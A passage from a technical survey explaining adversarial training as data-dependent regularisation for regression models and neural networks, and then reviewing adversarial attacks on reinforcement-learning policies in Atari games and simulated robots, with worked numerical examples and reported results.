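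They compared the methods on a dataset about abalone, a shellfish. The scores below are $R^2$ on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is equivalent to always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, λ by cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
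| Feature perturbations, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Models trained on perturbed features with the default radius predicted clean data as well as tuned ridge regression and performed better under attack. A fixed radius of 0.1 protected better against the ℓ∞ attack but lowered the score on clean data by a third.

The last row is surprising because training directly against input perturbations gave hardly any protection from them. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise. Its inner maximum has an exact formula, and they can solve the whole problem by repeatedly running kernel ridge regression, reweighting the examples each time. The input version requires a search for each perturbation, as in adversarial training of neural networks, and that search can miss the worst one.

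## Neural networks, where the penalty is approximate

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the dual norm of its weights gives the exact damage at every input. A neural network's slope changes from one input to the next, and no general formula gives its worst perturbation. Researchers have found penalties that are approximately right for small radii, or exact under narrower assumptions.

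### A penalty on the input gradient

The fast gradient sign method relies on a network's loss $L$ being nearly linear close to an input $x$. The gradient then takes the place of the weights, so the worst perturbation of radius ε adds ε times the gradient's dual norm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*.$$

For small radii, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues also treat training on half clean and half perturbed inputs, which halves the penalty's coefficient from ε to ε/2. Against an ℓ2 adversary, they recover a penalty that Drucker and LeCun had proposed in 1991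 without attackers in mind. Drucker and LeCun expected a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input to do better on new data.

We can check the approximation on linear regression, where the exact answer is known. The gradient of the squared residual $r^2$ is $-2rw$, so the penalty is $2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*$. This is the middle term of the expanded square in the previous section, so the approximation omits only the last term, $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$. In that section's ℓ∞ example, the gradient penalty is 0.6 and the true increase in the loss is 0.69.

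For a network, the missing part can be much larger. Suppose the loss near some input has slope 0.1 and curvature (second derivative) 10, in one dimension:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + 0.1\,\delta + 5\,\delta^2.$$

| Radius ε | Gradient penalty | True increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000105 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The penalty nearly equals the increase in loss at a radius of 0.001, but it is only a sixth of the increase at 0.1. If training reduced the slope to zero without changing the curvature, the penalty would also be zero, but an attack of radius 0.1 would still raise the loss by 0.05.

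Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. At matching strengths, the three methods produced networks with nearly the same gradients, clean accuracy and vulnerability. However, the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5 per cent of its range, or about 1.3/255. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is about six times as large. In the example above, increasing the radius sixfold multiplies the slope's contribution by six and the curvature's by 36.

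Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found a case where ordinary training leaves gradients needlessly large. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew with the square root of the number of inputs, or about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect when they enlarged MNIST digits for a linear SVM. The difference is probably due to the network's random starting weights, since an SVM's solution doesn't depend on where training starts. A network unit with $d$ inputs starts with weights of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum of their absolute values grows like $\sqrt{d}$, and the researchers found that training does not undo this. PGD training weakened the gradient's dependence on image size and, at high enough strengths, removed it,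 though by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

### A penalty on the network's largest stretch

The gradient of the loss describes how one number changes, but a classifier has a score for each class, called a logit, and a perturbation can change all of them.

Most modern image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into cells, and inside each cell it is an exact linear function. Its slopes there form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, with a row for each logit and a column for each input. If the whole perturbation set lies within one cell, the logits $f$ change by exactly $J\delta$, and the largest possible change is

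$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}.$$

The operator norm $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the greatest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector, with the input measured in the ℓp norm and the output in the ℓq norm. If both norms are ℓ2, it is the largest singular value of $J$.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that a form of PGD training is equivalent to adding this norm to the loss. Their theorem holds when the perturbation set fits inside one cell, in the limit where PGD takes infinitely large steps and projects back after each one. It also requires an adversary that maximises the distance between clean and perturbed logits, whereas Mądry and colleagues' adversary maximises the classification loss. The training it describes is therefore closer to TRADES, whose loss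 is also the clean loss plus a term for the change in output. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Roth and colleagues show that the attack has a similar form but don't prove an equivalence.

The large steps turn PGD into the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each round multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$, and rescales the result to length one. Suppose $J$ stretches the first input by 3 and the second by 1, and the search starts in the direction (0.3, 1). The matrix stretches that vector by a factor of 1.29. After one round the factor is 2.83, and after two it is 3.00, the maximum. A network does the two multiplications by running once forwards and once backwards, as it does in an attack step. A one-step attack stops after a single backward pass, in a direction determined by the loss, which may be far from the worst one.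 Roth and colleagues offer this as the reason one-step training and gradient penalties fail against attacks with many steps.

They tested the theorem on CIFAR-10 by replacing adversarial training with the penalty. They adjusted the penalty's strength until clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network, and then attacked both networks with ten-step PGD over a range of radii. The two methods gave equal robustness, both in a seven-layer network and in a much larger one. An older penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights gave hardly any protection at the same clean accuracy.

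The older penalty fails because it limits the network's slope everywhere. A good classifier should be flat around images of cats and dogs but change steeply somewhere between them, where there are no images. A penalty on the weights counts that steep change in full, even though it isn't part of the Jacobian at any training image. Consistent with this, Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training and their own penalty both enlarged the linear cells around real images but left those around random inputs unchanged.

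At practical radii the perturbation set spans many cells, so the theorem's first condition fails. Roth and colleagues reply that the Jacobian only needs to stay roughly constant, and in the networks they trained with either method, it did so up to the training radius. Ordinarily trained networks were much less linear, so the approximation is good partly because the training it describes makes networks more linear. The two methods' agreement under attack is still good evidence, although ten-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, and having one adjustable strength makes it easier to get a match.

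### Penalties on curvature

If adversarial training makes networks more linear, it must lower the curvature that the gradient penalty misses. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that it lowers curvature substantially. They then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial examples, and reported robustness comparable to that from adversarial training. In the one-dimensional example, lowering the curvature from 10 to 1 with the slope unchanged reduces the damage at a radius of 0.1 from 0.06 to 0.015.

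Curvature at the input itself says little about the loss further away. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) instead penalises the loss's largest departure from its linear approximation anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

For any network, the damage is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_* + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. In the example at ε = 0.1, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to the full 0.06.

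Finding γ takes a search, as adversarial training does, but a short one is enough. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, a network trained with this penalty and a two-step search classified 90.5 per cent of clean images correctly and 44.5 per cent under the strongest attack. Adversarial training with two steps gave zero accuracy under that attack and a much higher γ. With 20 steps, it brought γ down to about the same level as the penalty did with two. Training against weak attacks can therefore give false security by leaving the loss curved, while training against stronger attacks flattens it. A one-step search was too short even for the penalty, and accuracy under attack fell to 1.6 per cent.

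### Virtual adversarial training

All the penalties that involve the loss need the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed that need by penalising any change in the network's output probabilities $p$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a network gives an unlabelled picture a 90 per cent chance of being a cat and a 10 per cent chance of being a dog. A perturbation that lowers the chance of a cat to 80 per cent gives a divergence of 0.037, and one that raises it to 95 per cent gives 0.021. The penalty counts both changes, whether or not the picture shows a cat. In ordinary adversarial training, a perturbation that makes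 the network more confident in the right label does not increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method can't find the worst δ here, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, and so its gradient there is zero. The leading term is therefore the second-order one, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst δ lies in the direction in which the divergence curves most, which the power method can also find. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) approximated the gradient of the penalty with no more than two pairs of forward and backward passes.

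The method is useful when few examples are labelled and many are not, because the penalty applies to both kinds. In the 2015 experiments on MNIST, it beat every other training method except the best one at the time, which used an elaborate generative model. With few labels, it also beat the previous best on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and of toys (NORB). The 2017 version set new records on SVHN and CIFAR-10, also with few labels, but it added a term that rewards confident predictions, so the records can't be credited to the smoothness penalty alone. These results, all on clean data, make virtual adversarial training one of the clearer cases of regularisation in both senses. They also fit the earlier finding that adversarial training helps most when labelled examples are scarce.

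### A penalty on the length of the boundary

So far each penalty has been exact only for small radii or under special conditions. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, obtained one that is exact at every radius, by giving up the network. They consider two classes, count each error as 1 (the 0–1 loss), and let the classifier be any set $A$ of inputs that receive the label 1. Then

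$$\text{adversarial risk}(A) = \text{risk}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[P\big(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big) + P\big(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $A^c$ is the set of all other inputs. The added term is the boundary error from TRADES under another name.

This term behaves like the length of the boundary, because the inputs at risk fill a strip on each side of it, and a longer boundary has a larger strip. Mathematicians call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter because the strip has a width.

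Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The left third contains only class 0, the right third only class 1, and the middle third an equal mixture. Any boundary that runs from top to bottom through the middle third has a clean error of 1/6, however much it wiggles. With ε = 0.01, an adversary can cause errors on a further 0.005 of the inputs from each class if the boundary is straight and vertical, so the adversarial risk is 0.167 + 0.01 = 0.177. A winding boundary three times as long has an adversarial risk of about 0.197, provided its bends are wide compared with ε. The two boundaries are equally good under ordinary training, but adversarial training favours the straight one.

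*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under some conditions, this preference persists as ε shrinks to zero. Among classifiers with the lowest clean error, adversarial training then selects one with the smallest perimeter. The perimeter is weighted by the density of the data, so boundaries add less to it where inputs are rare. For larger radii and Euclidean distances, Bungert and colleagues prove that at least one of the best robust classifiers has a smooth boundary, even if the best ordinary classifier has a jagged one.

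Random noise sometimes pushes a misclassified input back across the decision boundary and corrects the error, so under the 0–1 loss the noisy risk can be lower than the clean risk. Training with random noise added to the inputs is the same as ordinary training on a blurred version of the data.

Searching over sets is hard, so Bungert and colleagues replace $A$ by a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1. The perimeter then becomes an adversarial total variation:

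$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{y=0}\Big(\sup_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)-u(x)\Big) + \mathbf{1}_{y=1}\Big(u(x)-\inf_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}u(x+\delta)\Big)\Big].$$

The new problem is convex, and thresholding its solution gives an optimal classifier for the original problem. Image denoising already has efficient algorithms for total variation, but adapting them isn't straightforward because the supremum makes the objective non-differentiable. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* takes a first step by rewriting the supremum of $u$ over a ball as the largest average of $u$ under any probability distribution on that ball. Each such average is linear in $u$. From this the paper derives the subgradients (substitutes for a gradient where a function has a kink) that such algorithms need.

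The analysis so far describes the best of all possible classifiers. A real network can represent only some classifiers, and its training minimises a smooth loss instead of the 0–1 loss.

### Training dynamics and benign overfitting

We can't tell where adversarial training will end up just from what it minimises. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works this out for models whose prediction depends on a single weighted sum of many inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent with a new example at each step. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty if the learning rate and penalty strength changed during training.

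The previous section's formula shows why. For Gaussian data, the average absolute residual is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square residual σ. Let κ be the norm of the weights divided by σ. If the learning rate is very small, differentiating the adversarial loss gives an effective ridge strength of

$$\lambda = \frac{0.8\,\varepsilon/\kappa + \varepsilon^2}{1 + 0.8\,\varepsilon\kappa}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the penalty's strength is 0.083 when κ is 1 and 0.010 when κ is 10. The penalty weakens as the residuals shrink relative to the weights. If training converges, κ settles, and the final weights are exactly those of ridge regression with the final λ. Converting ε to λ is still not simple, because λ depends on the weights it helps determine, but Sabelli gives an equation for the value at which λ and the weights are consistent.

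Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights, whereas a small enough constant rate does in ordinary least squares without noise. This may partly explain why adversarial training is so sensitive to the learning rate in practice.

For networks, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, ask when a model can fit its training data almost perfectly, even under attack, and still do well on new data. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch counts. Their simplified version has one attention layer and a fixed output layer. In their artificial data, one patch contains a signal of length $\|\mu\|$ that identifies the class, and the other patches contain only noise. The bounds on error are

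$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-K}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-K(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|)^2},$$

where $K$ grows with the ratio of signal to noise. If $K$ is 10 and the radius is half the length of the signal, the clean error is at most 0.005 per cent and the robust error at most 8 per cent.

The bounds hold in two regimes. At small radii, training proceeds much as it would without an adversary, and the attention layer learns to pick out the signal. At moderate radii, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learnt. Every patch keeps about the same weight, and the transformer becomes a linear model. It can still generalise, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples.

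The clean bound doesn't get worse as the radius grows. This is consistent with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because their trade-off depends on weak features that predict the label and break under attack, and this data has none. The theorem also requires the dimension of each patch to exceed the square of the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be 2.5 billion, while a whole image has 3,072 values. The researchers report that experiments on real images agree with their theory, but the proof doesn't cover such datasets.

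### Whether the word "regularisation" explains anything

Unlike a ridge penalty, the penalties in this section depend on the data. All except the perimeter also depend on the slopes or curvature of the network at that stage of training. One could object that describing adversarial training as regularisation is then largely uninformative, because any new objective equals the old one plus the difference between them. Since an adversary can only raise the loss, that difference will always look like a penalty.

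The objection is right about the identity alone, which is true by definition and so can't predict anything. Bungert and colleagues use this same subtraction to extend their result to regression, and they concede that the resulting penalty depends heavily on the data and that its geometric meaning is no longer obvious.

A penalty's dependence on the data needn't be a problem. In adversarial linear regression, the penalty depends on the residuals, which is why its radius needs no adjustment to the noise. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the data-dependent penalty reproduced the effect of adversarial training, but the data-independent one didn't. A penalty helps explain adversarial training if one can compute it separately, use it in place of the adversary and get a similar network. The operator norm passed that test on CIFAR-10, as did the gradient penalty at very small radii, and the reported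 results suggest the same for curvature.

Regularisation also has a stricter meaning in inverse problems, such as sharpening a blurred image, where exact inversion can magnify noise. If blurring shrinks some component of the image to a hundredth of its size, undoing the blur multiplies the noise in that component by 100. A convergent regularisation is a family of stable approximate inverses that approach the exact one as the noise vanishes. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, report that adversarial training meets this definition for linear problems, with a simple model that rescales each component separately. The subtraction argument doesn't establish this property.

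None of these results shows that adversarial training will lower test error. The penalties act at the training inputs, and their effect may not extend to others. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images as training went on. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found is the same kind of failure. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that replacing the network's activation functions with less sharply curved ones largely prevents robust overfitting. Because this change is built into the network, it limits curvature at every input, including those the adversary never reached during training.

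## Attacks on policies that act over time

A policy takes actions, collects rewards and moves through an environment. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that these extra components give an adversary more ways to attack than a classifier does. An adversary attacking a self-driving car can alter the observation by shifting the GPS reading while the car stays where it is. It can alter the action by turning the wheel further than the policy commanded, or the dynamics by making the road slippery. Altering the reward matters only during training, because a finished policy no longer learns from it.

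*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) distinguishes attacks on observations at test time, which change a finished policy's actions, from attacks on observations during training, which disrupt what the policy learns. Most experiments study test-time attacks, usually with an adversary that knows the policy's weights.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modelled such attacks with the state-adversarial MDP from the first section. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\hat s$ at most ε away, and the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$. Sun, Zheng and colleagues pointed out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) that this is equivalent to replacing the policy with one that acts in $s$ as the original would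 in $\hat s$, so a false observation can do harm only through the actions it causes.

### The first attacks on game-playing policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some policies as deep Q-networks and others with TRPO or A3C, two algorithms that, like PPO, learn action probabilities directly. Each policy's input was the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1.

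A game has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues treated the policy's preferred action as the correct one. They perturbed every frame with the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely. Treating the preferred action as correct is reasonable only if the policy already plays well.

In many cases, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, and 0.001 is about a quarter of the gap between adjacent levels. Rounding a perturbed frame to the nearest level would therefore restore the original, so an adversary could use perturbations this small only by changing the numbers inside the software, not by putting something in front of a camera.

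Huang and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 limit, which allowed the same total change but let the adversary concentrate it in a few pixels. Four frames have 28,224 pixels, so an average change of 0.001 per pixel is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. At a given ε, ℓ1 attacks did the most damage, although a person could see them.

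Attacks also transferred between policies. This was less predictable than for classifiers, because each policy gathers its own training data by playing, so two policies may have trained on quite different situations. Perturbations were less effective when made for a policy with different starting weights than when made for the target itself, and less effective still when made for a policy trained with another algorithm. Even these lowered the score significantly in most games.

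Deep Q-networks seemed more vulnerable than the other policies, including on Pong. But Huang and colleagues had at most three good policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and sometimes only one, so the differences between algorithms could reflect the individual policies tested.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, studied only A3C agents playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, but noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced it. Gradient-based perturbations succeeded with a radius of 0.001, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size, as with image classifiers.

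The attack did little harm when it perturbed only every tenth frame, because the policy can often recover from an isolated error. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike and the same perturbation keeps working for a while.

### Errors that a policy can and cannot recover from

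Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of forcing an error at each step of an episode that lasts 200 steps. If the policy can't recover from any error, the chance that it finishes the episode is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

On average it completes about 86 steps before the first error and loses the other 114, or 57 per cent of the episode. A policy that recovers by the next step loses about 1 per cent of its steps. The car from the first section, which takes four steps on average to get off the verge, loses about 4 per cent.

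The attack changes the same share of actions in all three cases, so a test that counted changed actions would score the policies equally. The policy that can't recover would finish 90 per cent of its episodes only if the chance of a forced error fell to about 0.05 per cent per step, or one error in 1,900 steps.

Real tasks have moments of both kinds. In Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen has time to come back. If it moves the wrong way just before the ball arrives, the policy loses the point, though not the whole game. An adversary who can choose when to attack can target such a moment instead of relying on chance.

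### Choosing the moment

An episode of 200 steps has $2^{200}$ possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to try. A3C learns to estimate the value of each state alongside the policy, and Kos and Song instead perturbed a frame only when this estimate was above a threshold. In Pong, a high estimate meant that the policy was close to winning a point. They perturbed about 120 frames per episode this way, compared with 125 when they perturbed every tenth frame, but did much more damage.

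Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at how strongly the policy prefers one action to another. They attacked only when the gap between its most and least likely actions was large:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s).$$

When the ball is far away, a Pong policy might assign probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 to moving up, moving down and staying still, so $c$ is 0.03. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so $c$ is 0.88. For deep Q-networks, Lin and colleagues first converted the Q-values into probabilities. At the chosen steps, they looked for a perturbation that would make the policy take its least preferred action.

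Across five Atari games, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score on average as much as attacking every step. Deep Q-networks were more vulnerable than A3C policies in most of the games but not in Pong, contrary to what Huang and colleagues had found. The two groups used different attacks and trained their own policies, so their disagreement is another reason not to rank the algorithms on this evidence.

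The gap $c$ measures a policy's confidence in its choice of action, not how much that choice affects the score. A policy may strongly favour one action when the choice makes no difference to the score, or have low confidence at a dangerous moment because such moments were rare in training. For a well-trained policy, confidence is probably high at important moments often enough for the rule to work.

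Lin and colleagues also designed an enchanting attack, which aims to steer a policy into a particular state. They trained a network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, searched for a sequence that would lead to the target state, and perturbed each frame to make the policy take the next action in that sequence. After every step they planned again, in case the previous perturbation had failed. In three of the five games, more than 70 per cent of attempts succeeded when the target was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

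### The most changed action and the most costly one

Some of a policy's wrong actions can be much worse than others, whereas a classifier's answer is usually just right or wrong. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) therefore defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value, more likely. They noted that making the best action less likely, as Huang and colleagues had done, doesn't necessarily achieve this.

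Suppose a policy chooses at random among three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, and an adversary has two perturbations available:

| | Probability of best action (Q = 10) | Probability of second action (Q = 9) | Probability of worst action (Q = 0) | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8.70 |
| First perturbation | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 8.85 |
| Second perturbation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.70 |

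The first perturbation halves the probability of the best action, yet the policy does slightly better than before because it takes the worst action less often. The second lowers the probability of the best action by less but reduces the policy's value by 2 units.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested their attack on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It lowered the score more than Huang and colleagues' method did, and so did a much cruder attack that tried several random perturbations and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value. Random search is more likely to work here than on images, because the pole policy receives only four numbers and the car policy only two. The result also shows that policies can be vulnerable without the thousands of inputs that the linear explanation of adversarial examples relies on.

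These attacks depend on an accurate Q-function, but PPO learns only the value of each state. An adversary could look for the false observation with the lowest value, but that is the value of the state the policy seems to be in, while the harm depends on the action it takes in its real state. In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks that avoid this problem.

The maximal-action-difference attack, or MAD, ignores value altogether. It looks for the false observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most:

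$$\max_{\|\hat s - s\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Virtual adversarial training penalises this quantity in a classifier. For a robot whose actions are normally distributed with a fixed spread, the quantity measures how far the average action moves.

The robust Sarsa attack first learns a Q-function by observing the finished policy at work. (Sarsa is a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values from the actions a policy actually takes.) A penalty keeps the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly, because such jumps would misdirect the gradient search. The attack then looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest value in the true state:

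$$\min_{\|\hat s - s\|\le\varepsilon} Q^\pi\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on simulated walking robots, whose policies observe numbers such as joint angles and speeds. In Walker2d, which has two legs, a PPO policy scored 4,620 on average without an attack. With a radius of 0.05 on normalised observations, random noise lowered the score to 4,480. At the same radius, MAD, which aims for the largest change of action, lowered the score to 4,469, which is 3 per cent below the score without an attack. Robust Sarsa, which aims at value, lowered it to 914, which is 80 per cent below.

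In Humanoid, which simulates a more complicated body, the two attacks were almost equally harmful, lowering the score from 5,271 to 1,140 and 1,036 respectively.

The two aims diverge when some changes of action have little effect. Pong has six actions, but Kos and Song found that they have only three distinct effects: up, down and no movement. An attack can therefore change the policy's action without changing how the paddle moves. Similarly, the car from the first section loses 2 units of value if it is forced to swerve in the lane, but none if it is forced to swerve on the verge, where both actions have the same effect. MAD treats the two changes as equal because the action changes completely in both cases. The aims coincide if larger changes of action always reduce value more, which may be roughly true of a body that needs nearly every joint to keep its balance.

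### Adversaries that plan ahead

Even robust Sarsa evaluates each action in isolation. Its Q-function gives the action's value if no further attacks follow, but the adversary will attack the next step too.

Suppose an adversary can force a delivery robot to make one of two errors at a junction. One sends the robot on a detour that loses it 2 units of reward. The other sends it to the top of a staircase, where it would normally turn back and lose only 1. The detour is the worse error according to the Q-function. But if the adversary attacks again at the staircase, the robot falls and loses 100. The adversary can find this plan only if it accounts for its own later attacks.

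Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained adversaries by reinforcement learning. When the policy under attack is fixed, it becomes part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. Its action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Solving this MDP exactly gives the strongest possible adversary for a given perturbation radius. Zhang and colleagues approximated this solution by training a neural network with PPO. Training requires trying many attacks on the policy and observing the rewards, but not access to the policy's weights or gradients.

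The table gives average scores for PPO policies in four simulated robots. The last column is for an adversary designed by Sun and colleagues.

| Robot and ℓ∞ radius | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | Learned adversary (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
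| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In Ant and HalfCheetah, robust Sarsa brings the robot almost to a standstill, and the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues makes it run backwards, which gives a negative score. MAD reduced the score of the Walker2d policy here by 36 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the different Walker2d policy in the 2020 experiment. The harm done by a given attack can therefore vary a lot between policies trained for the same task.

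An adversary has more trouble learning which observation to show the policy when observations are larger. Ant's policy receives 111 numbers, and a policy that plays Atari games receives thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues split the problem into two steps. Their adversary learns only which action to make the policy take, or in which direction to push the action probabilities. A gradient calculation then finds the observation that comes closest to causing this. The Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the adversary has much less to learn. Sun and colleagues proved that the best adversary of this kind is as strong as the best adversary overall if the second step is solved exactly. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' adversary, theirs requires access to the policy's weights.

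In Pong, with a radius of only 0.0002, Sun and colleagues' adversary reduced a deep Q-network's score from the highest possible, 21, to the lowest, −21. Huang and colleagues' method of making the best action less likely reduced it to −10. In Road Runner, with a radius of 0.0005, Sun and colleagues' adversary reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, while the attack that favours the worst action reduced it to 5,765. After the same number of training steps, an adversary that had to learn to produce the whole perturbed image left the scores at 20 in Pong and 43,615 in Road Runner. In principle it would be just as strong, but it had not learnt a good attack in that time.

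Sun and colleagues describe their attack as stronger than earlier ones in every environment, but their HalfCheetah results include an exception. No method that trains a network is guaranteed to find the strongest adversary, so each score in the table is an upper limit on the policy's worst-case score.

Some of a policy's vulnerability does not come from neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a small grid in which an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. They computed the agent's best policy exactly, as a table with one action for each cell, and then let an adversary report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The adversary repeatedly made the agent run into a trap. An image's correct label stays the same if the perturbation radius is small enough, but in the grid the reported cell is a place the agent could have been, and the best action there can be wrong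 in its true cell.

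## Perturbed observations: what can be proved about policies

The best policy for an ordinary MDP can fail badly under false observations, as in the grid with traps, and it isn't obvious that a best policy exists under them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) to work out which facts about ordinary MDPs still hold.

### The state-adversarial MDP and similar models

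In the general form of the SA-MDP, the adversary's false report $\nu(s)$ can be any state in a perturbation set $B(s)$, which need not be defined by a radius. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule $\nu$, so it always makes the same report in the same state.

Other models also add uncertainty to an MDP, but in different places:

| Model | What the agent sees | What an adversary controls |
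|---|---|---|
| Partially observed MDP (POMDP) | An observation with fixed probabilities | Nothing |
| SA-MDP | A report from $B(s)$ | The report |
| Robust MDP | The true state | Rewards or transition probabilities |
| Two-player Markov game | The true state | Its own actions, which change the true state |

In a POMDP, a GPS receiver might report the wrong street one time in ten, whatever the driver does. A driver who knows that rate can calculate how likely each street is. An adversary chooses its false reports based on the driver's policy, so they have no fixed rate.

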